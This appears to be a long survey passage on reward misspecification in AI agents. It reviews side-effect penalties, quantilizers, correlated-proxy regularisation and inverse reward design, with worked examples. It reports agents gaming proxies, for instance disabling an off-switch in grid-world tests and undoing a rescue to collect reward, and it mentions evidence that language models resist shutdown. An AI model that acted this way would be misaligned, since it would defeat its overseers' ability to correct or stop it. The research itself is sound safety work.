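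The designer then includes the features with the highest sensitivity, those where a unit of budget adds the most true reward. By Theorem 3, any efficient increase in the resulting proxy also increases the true reward, provided the agent stays close enough to the current state, because budget moves from features where it adds less true reward to features where it adds more. The sensitivities change as the agent moves, and the designer must choose features again, so the agent has to change the world slowly enough for the designer to update the proxy in time.

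This procedure can stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can include only two features and the recommender is at (8, 3.46, 3.46, 3.46), which is worth 18.4. The last three features tie for the highest sensitivity, so no pair of features meets the theorem's condition.

Proposition 5 avoids the problem by combining the remedies. Each proxy includes the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the agent freezes all the others. In the example, the first proxy covers revenue and engagement quality, and the agent brings both to 6.16. With the second, it brings revenue and diversity to 5, and with the third, it does the same for engagement quality and well-being. The true reward rises from 18.4 to 19.3, then to 19.6, and then to the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to a best state if returns diminish in a suitable sense.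 The process can settle only where all sensitivities are equal and the agent has used the whole budget, and under their assumptions any such state is the best available.

Neth replies that the designer used a proxy because certain measurements were unavailable, and these remedies require those same measurements. The designer must be able to measure each feature on the list, since the list changes over time. Calculating sensitivities requires knowing the true reward, and an agent can hardly hold a feature constant if nobody can measure it. The convergence result also relies on compactness, so Neth's objections to that condition apply here too.

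The reply is convincing for features that nobody can measure, but less so for features that are merely expensive to measure. A company might survey its users' well-being twice a year, which is too rarely to train a recommender on the results but often enough to decide what the next proxy should include. Even then, the company would have to trust that the agent was efficient and did little damage between surveys.

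### Penalties for side effects

Another group of methods tries to protect omitted features without listing them, by penalising the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid the penalty but will still break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

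The choice of baseline can also create exploits. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent takes it off the belt so that nobody eats it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. When the task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

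A stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. It has a different weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

The measure of deviation matters too. A simple choice is to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, but any irreversible change then earns the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

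d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states.

Because this average gives every state the same weight, it can penalize similar damage very differently. Suppose a house has many vases and the agent cannot repair a broken one. Breaking the first vase makes the half of all states in which it is intact unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.25 for the second vase, 0.125 for the third and less than 0.001 for the eleventh, so an agent that has broken ten vases has almost no reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps using human feedback, but then the designer is again choosing what matters.

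Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and penalises changes in its ability to earn them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect in a small grid world.

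They compared versions of the method in five such worlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
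| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Vase |
| Attainable utility, penalty only for decreases | Off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, one step ahead | Off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, nine steps ahead | None |

In the off-switch test, an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that is off, so penalising only decreases in what the agent can achieve does not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Penalising increases as well helps only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at the first step has a value of 250, and waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although shutdown would reduce the value by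 250. If the agent looks nine steps ahead, the penalty reflects the full difference. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases also gives the agent less reason to make improvements that people would welcome.

These experiments are a proof of concept in tiny worlds. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in larger worlds. Turner and colleagues expect their own method to scale better and speculate that a few auxiliary rewards related to the task would be enough. For example, an agent that had first learned to handle vases would later avoid disturbing them. But the penalty discourages only side effects that affect the agent's auxiliary rewards, so the designer still has to choose features, now for the penalty instead of the reward. Both methods also depend on how the agent represents states. If that representation leaves out the vase,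 neither method can penalize the agent for breaking it.

The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and every chance to earn auxiliary reward, so the agent never finishes its task if λ is above 1. If λ is too small, the side effects return. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best true performance, but a designer who cannot measure true performance could not do this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the agent is running, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though this presumably covers only outcomes that somebody can recognise as undesirable.

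### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Designers can also restrict an agent to behaviour similar to what they already trust. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) ranks actions by proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best one. The actions might come from a record of what people ordinarily do. Krakovna and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative to side-effect penalties.

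Suppose one in 10,000 of those ordinary actions badly damages something the proxy omits. Choosing from the top tenth makes each action at most ten times as likely as before, so the chance of damage is at most one in 1,000. This holds even if the harmful actions have the highest proxy reward, in which case an agent that maximised the proxy would always choose a harmful one.

The protection weakens when the agent makes many choices. Three choices in a row, each from the top tenth of actions, can make a particular sequence a thousand times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer also cannot discover a good action that people never take, and it repeats harms that are common in ordinary behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues add that quantilization provides no measure of side effects.

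Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on the same idea. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commuting times when people drive normally. They therefore call a reward a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives an agent less true reward than the base policy gets. The car that stops forever on the highway ramp fits this definition, because human drivers hardly ever do that and the correlation no longer holds when a car does.

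This definition is less demanding than that of Skalse and colleagues, since a proxy may disagree with the true reward about many policies without counting as hackable. It also makes a guarantee possible. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

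The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions is from the base policy's. If the new policy is limited to state-action pairs that make up half of the base policy's mix, and keeps their relative proportions, χ² is 1. If those pairs make up a fifth of the mix, χ² is 4.

The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. An agent can raise the proxy by exploiting the remainder, but a policy at divergence χ² can raise the remainder by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

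Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions and uses the KL divergence instead of χ². Small differences in action can add up over time. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy when only actions are compared, yet it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the two policies reach reveals this difference. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, although χ² still penalises very unusual text much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

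They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, on a language model, and on a small simulated world where a robot waters tomatoes. The tomato robot's proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants appear watered from there. In the insulin task, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized saving money, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

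| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

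In every task, the agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty. With the penalty, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11% in the epidemic simulation. A likely explanation is that good epidemic policies differ greatly from the base policy, so the penalty rules them out along with the bad ones.

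The results also somewhat overstate how well each method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at its best penalty strength, judged by true reward. A designer without access to the true reward would have to guess the strength. The theory provides a suggested strength, but calculating it requires r, which also depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² penalty on states worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so a rough guess may be good enough. They also note that the formula does not guarantee any improvement. It allows a designer to avoid hacking, if necessary by staying with the base policy.

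### Limiting optimisation and stopping in time

Marklund and colleagues treat keeping an agent close to a base policy as one way to limit its capability, along with stopping its training early. In their Goldilocks' Law, the agent chooses a probability distribution over policies. It maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment. Raising λ lets the agent move further from that uniform distribution in pursuit of the proxy reward.

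The law guarantees only that some proxy and some λ beat the uninformed choice. The designer's proxy may not be one that does, and the improvement may be tiny, which would be worth little if the uninformed policy is useless. Marklund and colleagues summarise the result more boldly, writing that the right constraint on capability averts catastrophe and "yields valuable outcomes". They recognise that limiting capability also limits what an AI system can contribute, and they suggest updating the proxy from human feedback while the agent works, but they prove nothing about that approach.

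Neth proposes a similar method that requires much less knowledge than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies. The designer lets the agent optimise the best proxy available, stops it when the true reward starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy and tries again. The designer needs only a sense of whether the true reward is rising or falling. In the recommender example, if the agent follows the route described earlier, the designer would stop it at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state. But the method is not guaranteed to improve on the starting point, because the true reward may fall from the beginning.

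Neth admits that even this much knowledge can be hard to get. The effects of optimisation may be delayed, so the designer may stop too late. The designer may also not know what caused a decline. A platform's users might become less happy because of its recommendations or because of a recession, and a designer who guesses wrong will either stop a useful system or keep a harmful one running.

The method also fails if the agent prevents people from switching it off. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still considers it easier to build an AI system that accepts being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every state the world might reach.

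## Can an agent infer what the designer left out?

The remedies in the previous section mostly take the proxy reward as given and limit how the agent may pursue it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) proposes that the agent instead treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. The agent can then estimate which parts of the proxy it can trust, but it still needs a way to decide what to do about the rest.

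### A written reward as evidence

In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward for maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, and the robot behaves well on them. After deployment it encounters lava. Because Alice's maps had no lava, a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on them, so the reward she chose is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

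Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, the agent considers which other rewards the designer could have written.

Their central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Let μ̃ be the feature expectations of a robot that pursues the proxy weights w̃ in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true weights w* writes w̃ is then

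P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · μ̃)

The product w* · μ̃ is the true return of the robot's behaviour during training. β measures how well the designer chooses proxy rewards. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and when β is large, almost always picks one of the best.

### From the proxy to a posterior

Bayes' rule turns this around. If P(w) is the agent's prior belief that the true weights are w, its belief after seeing the proxy, called the posterior, is

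P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · μ̃) / Z(w)

The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β w · μ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where μ denotes the feature expectations each proxy would produce.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target. One takes 6 steps over dirt, and the other takes 4 steps and crosses one patch of grass. Each step has a reward of −1. The designer can write proxy A, which sends the robot over the dirt, or proxy B, which sends it across the grass. The designer writes A. The agent assigns equal probability to two possible values of the true weight on grass, −3 and 0.

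If the weight is −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −7. With β = 1, the designer would write A with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷), or 0.73. If the weight is 0, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and that probability is 0.12. The posterior probability that the designer minds grass is therefore 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. It would stay at 0.5 with β = 0 and rise above 0.999 with β = 5.

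The numerator e⁻⁶ is the same for both candidate weights because the dirt route contains no grass. The agent can therefore learn about the weight only from the normalising constant, which includes the behaviour the designer could have chosen but did not.

This constant also makes the calculation hard. Real proxies have continuous weights, so the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, and finding μ for each one requires solving a planning problem. The constant also differs between candidate true weights, so it does not cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

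The first method draws a finite sample of proxies, plans once for each, and sums the results instead of computing the integral. Including the candidate w itself among the proxies was found to help.

The second approximation integrates over the robot's possible trajectories instead of over proxies, and raises the result to the power β. This amounts to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward from demonstrations. The agent works out how it would have behaved in training under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times. In the example with two routes and β = 1, this gives the same answer as the exact calculation, because each route corresponds to one proxy.

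### Why uncertainty is not enough

We can add a third feature that counts lava cells. Neither training route contains lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of the normalising constant, and its posterior equals its prior. More generally, the agent learns nothing about the reward along any direction in feature space in which the training behaviours do not differ.

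Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. On a new map, a short route takes 5 steps and crosses one lava cell, and a long route takes 8 steps and avoids the lava.

| Weight on lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | 5 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −15 | −8 |

An agent that maximises its average reward over the possible weights takes the short route through the lava. Because the reward is linear in the weights, averaging over them is the same as using the average weight on lava, which is 0. The agent therefore behaves as it would under a proxy that ignored lava, even though it is uncertain about lava's value. It would take the long route only if the average weight on lava were below −3.

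Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning instead. The agent draws a set of possible reward weights from its posterior, finds the lowest reward each behaviour would get under any of them, and chooses the behaviour for which that lowest reward is highest. In the example, the agent chooses the long route.

### Worst compared with what?

If an agent plans for the worst case, adding the same constant to the features of every route can change which route it chooses, even though this doesn't change which route is better under any given weights or on average.

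In the example, the short route has 5 steps and 1 lava cell, and the long route has 8 steps and no lava. If we subtract the short route's features from both, the short route is worth 0 whatever the weights are. The long route then has 3 steps and −1 lava cells, so it is worth 7, −3 or −13, depending on whether lava's weight is −10, 0 or +10. Its worst case is −13, which occurs when lava is valuable and the long route misses it. That is lower than the short route's 0, so the cautious agent walks through the lava.

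The agent therefore needs a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. One gives the initial state a value of zero under every set of weights, so an agent that is very uncertain about the reward tends to stay where it is. Another uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes the agent fall back on that behaviour. The third compares each trajectory with the other trajectories available under the same weights. The training features worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the test maps resembled the training maps closely enough for the robot to find a familiar kind of route. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

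They also compared two ways of taking the minimum. The agent can look for the worst weights for a whole trajectory, or for the worst weights at each step separately. The per-step method is more pessimistic, because it can combine penalties that no single reward function contains, but it was substantially more reliable. This is probably because the agent has only a limited sample of weights. Suppose a route crosses three kinds of unfamiliar terrain, each with an independent weight of −10, 0 or +10, and the agent draws 20 samples. At least one sample almost certainly gives −10 to any particular terrain, but the chance that at least one of the 20 samples gives −10 to all three is only 53%.

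### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with four types of terrain: dirt, grass, target and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell when it used inverse reward design and when it took the proxy literally.

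In the first of four conditions, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, so it could detect that the weight on the lava indicator had made no difference in training, as in the worked example.

The second condition had two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava if the proxy relied on the sensor that registered lava as a target. With inverse reward design, the robot treated a reward based on the other sensor as equally likely. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, a lava cell is worth −0.2 in the worst case, while a real target is worth 1 according to both sensors, so the cautious robot goes to the real target.

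The other two conditions removed the indicators, so the robot had only the 50 numbers per cell, whose pattern depends on the terrain. The designer wanted to give a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In the raw-observation condition, the proxy was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, the proxy depended only on the classifier's label for each cell.

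Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reduced contact with lava in the first two conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. Nobody had told the robot what lava was, but many linear functions of the 50 numbers fit the three familiar terrains equally well and assigned different values to lava, so lava's worst-case value was low.

Every method did worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because a single mislabelled cell can lead it astray. If the classifier labels one lava cell in ten as a target, a map with five lava cells contains at least one false target 41% of the time, and the robot will seek it out.

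Inverse reward design also had a harder problem. The agent reasoned about rewards that are linear in the 50 raw numbers, but the behaviour it had to explain came from a reward based on labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. It had to find a linear reward that would produce the same behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about that reward. Finding the reward was much easier when the proxy was itself linear in the raw numbers.

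The experiment shows that the idea can work when the agent observes more than the proxy uses, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method would work in practice. The worlds were tiny and the designers were simulated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their form of worst-case planning by comparing results in versions of the first two conditions, which a designer who had forgotten about lava could not have done.

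### What the inference cannot recover

The agent can infer the true reward only if it considers that reward possible. If no weighted sum of its features comes close to what Alice wants, as is probably true of the colour-coded terrain described earlier, every reward in the posterior is wrong, and planning for the worst of them guarantees nothing about the true one. Inverse reward design therefore moves the choice of features from the designer's reward to the agent's hypotheses. This helps if the hypotheses use a richer set of features than the designer's reward does, as in Lavaland, where the agent reasoned about 50 raw numbers.

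Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that caution also has a drawback, since their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. In the worked example, the long route saves 7 if the unfamiliar cell is harmful but loses 13 if it is valuable, and on average it loses 3. They expect the agent will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

The agent's model of the designer may be wrong too. Under that model, serious mistakes in training are rare because the designer would notice them. Suppose the designer of the map with two routes dislikes grass damage but never checks for it, and so accepts proxy B, which sends the robot across the grass. The agent then assigns a 77% probability to grass not mattering if β = 1, and 99% if β = 5, which represents more trust in the designer. Inverse reward design therefore protects best against harms that were absent from training, and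 can make matters worse when a harm was present but the designer overlooked it.

Reinforcement-learning practitioners also struggle to design rewards, as Booth and colleagues found using a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a 2025 study of 11 practitioners, used the same world.

Marklund and colleagues have a theorem on how much information a safe proxy must contain, and they apply it to rewards that an agent infers from a designer's message. The inferred reward can contain no more information about the true reward than the message did, whatever method the agent uses to infer it.

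### One reward for each environment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had no human designers in their experiment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested the same model of the designer with real people. Designers usually look for one reward that works in several training environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each environment, and combined them by multiplying the likelihoods:

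P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w)

Each reward has to be right only about the features that matter in its own environment. The others fill in the rest.

In one study, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders to set rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single joint reward. It also reduced regret, the shortfall in true reward from the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments.

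Part of this gain came from dividing the work, and part from treating a reward as evidence. To separate the two, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the jointly written rewards. On the grid maps, the inference reduced regret, although separate rewards still did better. The robots planned with the average of the posterior. The inference can therefore help even without worst-case planning, at least for features that appear somewhere in training.

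The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-off was easy to set with either method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. The participants also had an easier task than real designers, because Ratner and colleagues showed them the desired path and asked for a reward that would produce it. The participants didn't have to decide what good behaviour was, so the studies could not detect the kind of oversight described above.

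### Asking about second-best behaviour

A finished reward mainly reveals which behaviour the designer considers best in training. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) get more information by asking the designer to choose between rewards that lead to worse behaviour.

They illustrate this with a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The three flights below fit their example.

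| Flight | Price | Cost to Alice, counting inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, one stop | $6 | 14 |
| Overnight, nonstop | $7 | 10 |
| Daytime, one stop | $8 | 13 |

Alice writes a reward that penalises price and the number of stops. The program picks the $7 flight out of three, which is the right one, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. Later it buys her a cheap overnight flight when she would have preferred a daytime one. Ordinary inverse reward design cannot prevent this, because the $7 flight is the best of the original three for any overnight penalty below $6, including zero.

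The program now asks Alice to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One considers only price and would buy the $6 flight. The other also penalises overnight flights by $3 and would buy the $8 flight. Alice would want neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, which is rational only if her overnight penalty is above $2. Her two answers together put the penalty between $2 and $6.

Asking the designer to choose from small sets of rewards can reveal far more than asking once for the best of all of them. With ten possible rewards, a single choice of the best has ten possible outcomes, while enough pairwise comparisons can reveal the complete ranking, which has about 3.6 million possible orderings. Small sets also make the inference require less computation, because the normalising constant sums over only the few rewards the designer could choose from.

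Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of query. A discrete query asks the designer to choose from a short list of complete rewards. A feature query fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the remaining few, for example with a slider. The agent chooses the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the part due to the designer's inconsistency.

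They tested both kinds of query on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features, and on a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. After as few as five queries, even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing queries for their information gain improved the results substantially. Building a list one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

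Mindermann and colleagues made the true reward quadratic, so that it depended on products of features as well as on the features themselves, but the queries offered only linear rewards. An agent that allowed for quadratic rewards still did well, because it learned from the behaviour each linear reward would cause and not from the formula. An agent that assumed a linear true reward became very confident but had high regret. Worst-case planning would have done little to protect it, because it considered few other rewards plausible.

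All the designers in these tests were simulated, and they made errors exactly as the agent assumed, with the same β. The tests also assumed that it is no harder to choose accurately from longer lists, which seems unlikely for people. Queries about a training environment cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, using Lavaland as their example.

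### Looking for environments where the reward fails

The designer has to see an environment that contains a missing feature to learn about it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the agent propose such environments. The designer writes a reward for some initial cases, and the agent infers a posterior over the true reward. It then searches a large collection of possible environments for the one where it would learn most about the true reward from the designer's next revision. The current reward tends to fail in the environments it selects.

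If the designer responds by adding a feature, the agent recalculates its posterior from all the earlier rewards, using the longer list of features. An old reward that left out the new feature can still be informative about it if the behaviours available in the old environment differed in that feature.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward made of six features such as speed and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, regret fell faster with this method than when the designer revised the reward on random environments or on the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to where a reward would fail. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

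They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The method led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. Some of the most useful environments involved no violation, only a car that narrowly missed another, so a designer who searched only for violations would not have found them.

The agent can only propose environments from its collection, so it can't propose one with lava if its simulator has none. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the collection covers everything the robot will meet, and that a very different world can still cause failures nobody anticipated. When the collection includes an unfamiliar thing, the method has an advantage over worst-case planning because the designer can tell the agent whether that thing is lava or gold.

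### Recent extensions

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also starts from the designer's reward, and adds a correction learned from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Training keeps the correction close to zero on pairs that the designer's reward already ranks as people do, and concentrates it on pairs that the designer's reward ranks wrongly. Some of the trajectories come from a reference policy, such as an older system, because comparing two trajectories with the same fault may not expose it.

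Inference over rewards has been slow because it requires so much planning. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this planning for agents that learn from demonstrations. They first infer the long-term value of each action, then derive the reward from it in one step. Deriving the values from a reward would require solving the whole task. Their method works on two Atari games from raw pixels, a first for approaches that infer a full distribution over rewards. One approximation to inverse reward design treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations, so the same shortcut might make inverse reward design practical in larger worlds, but they did not test this. They also note that the method learns its uncertainty only where it has data, and recommend adding examples from outside the expert's behaviour.

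Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) develop worst-case planning further in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, without using a model of the designer. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they assume that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under some base policy. They then plan for the worst reward that satisfies this assumption.

Scale every reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Any reward in the set is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a new policy gains g in proxy reward and is at a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the base policy, its true gain in the worst case is

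r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² removes the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy gain accounts for. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the proxy gain accounts for the whole change, and the true reward rises by at least 0.8. The earlier formula of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a rise of only 0.5. At χ² = 4, the two bounds are almost the same, at −0.24 and −0.25.

This approach also has a reference point, since every candidate reward has the same average under the base policy. It does not protect against exploits in states the base policy never visits, where the worst case is unlimited.

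Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues on the same five tasks. Liu's method achieved better worst-case returns, which it optimises, but its true reward was only competitive.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. This rules out implausible rewards, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features an agent could exploit. But its advantage depended on knowing the right features. When they judged the agents by worst-case rewards that could include features missing from training, such as political cost in the epidemic task, this version did worse, while the unrestricted one hardly changed.

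## What goes wrong when a reward is learned over too few or too many features?

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that a designer has written. Many systems instead learn a reward from people's demonstrations of a task, their corrections while a robot works, or their comparisons of two of its attempts. People then don't have to set the weights, but somebody still has to choose which features the reward can depend on. The learner attributes people's behaviour to the wrong features if it has too few, and gives weight to features that merely happened to accompany good behaviour if it has too many.

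### Matching an expert's features

Abbeel and Ng introduced a way to learn from demonstrations without knowing the expert's weights. The learner tries to produce the same feature expectations as the expert. Course slides from McGill University (2024) state why this is enough:

if ‖μ(π) − μ(π\*)‖₁ ≤ ε, then |w · μ(π) − w · μ(π\*)| ≤ ε for every w with entries between −1 and 1

Here π\* is the expert's policy, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Each difference is multiplied by a weight no larger than 1, so the returns cannot differ by more than that sum.

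In each round, the learner looks for the weights under which the expert beats all the learner's earlier policies by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on the reward they define. The algorithm stops when the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes few rounds and that the learner performs almost as well as the expert, even though it may never recover the expert's actual reward.

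The guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the given features. If the reward also includes a remainder e(s) of size up to δ, two policies with identical feature expectations can differ in true return by as much as 2δ/(1 − γ), which is also the limit on the loss from scoring states by category. More demonstrations do not reduce this limit, just as better training does not reduce teaching risk.

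Even with the right features, many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. All-zero weights explain any behaviour at all, as slides from the University of Toronto point out. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves the ambiguity by choosing, among all the ways of behaving that match the expert's features, the most random one. If actions have predictable outcomes, this gives each trajectory ξ the probability

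P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(w · f(ξ))

where f(ξ) lists the total of each feature along the trajectory. The learner raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model predicts, lowers the weight of any feature that the expert collects less of, and stops when the two agree. The method has the same performance guarantees as earlier ones and tolerates noisy demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues used it to model how drivers choose their routes.

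A robot can carry coffee across a room by four routes: one passes a laptop, one passes a seated person, one passes both and one passes neither. The demonstrator cares only about avoiding the person, and chooses equally often between the two routes that do so. If the robot's only feature is whether it passes the laptop, that feature averages 0.5 across the demonstrations. A weight of zero makes the robot equally likely to take any of the four routes, which also gives an average of 0.5. The robot's behavior therefore matches the demonstrations exactly on that feature, but because the reward has no feature for the person, the robot passes them half the time.

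### Corrections that the features cannot explain

A person who cares about something missing from the robot's features will still correct the robot, and most corrections change some feature that the robot does have. A common learning rule treats that change as the purpose of the correction:

new w = w + α · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

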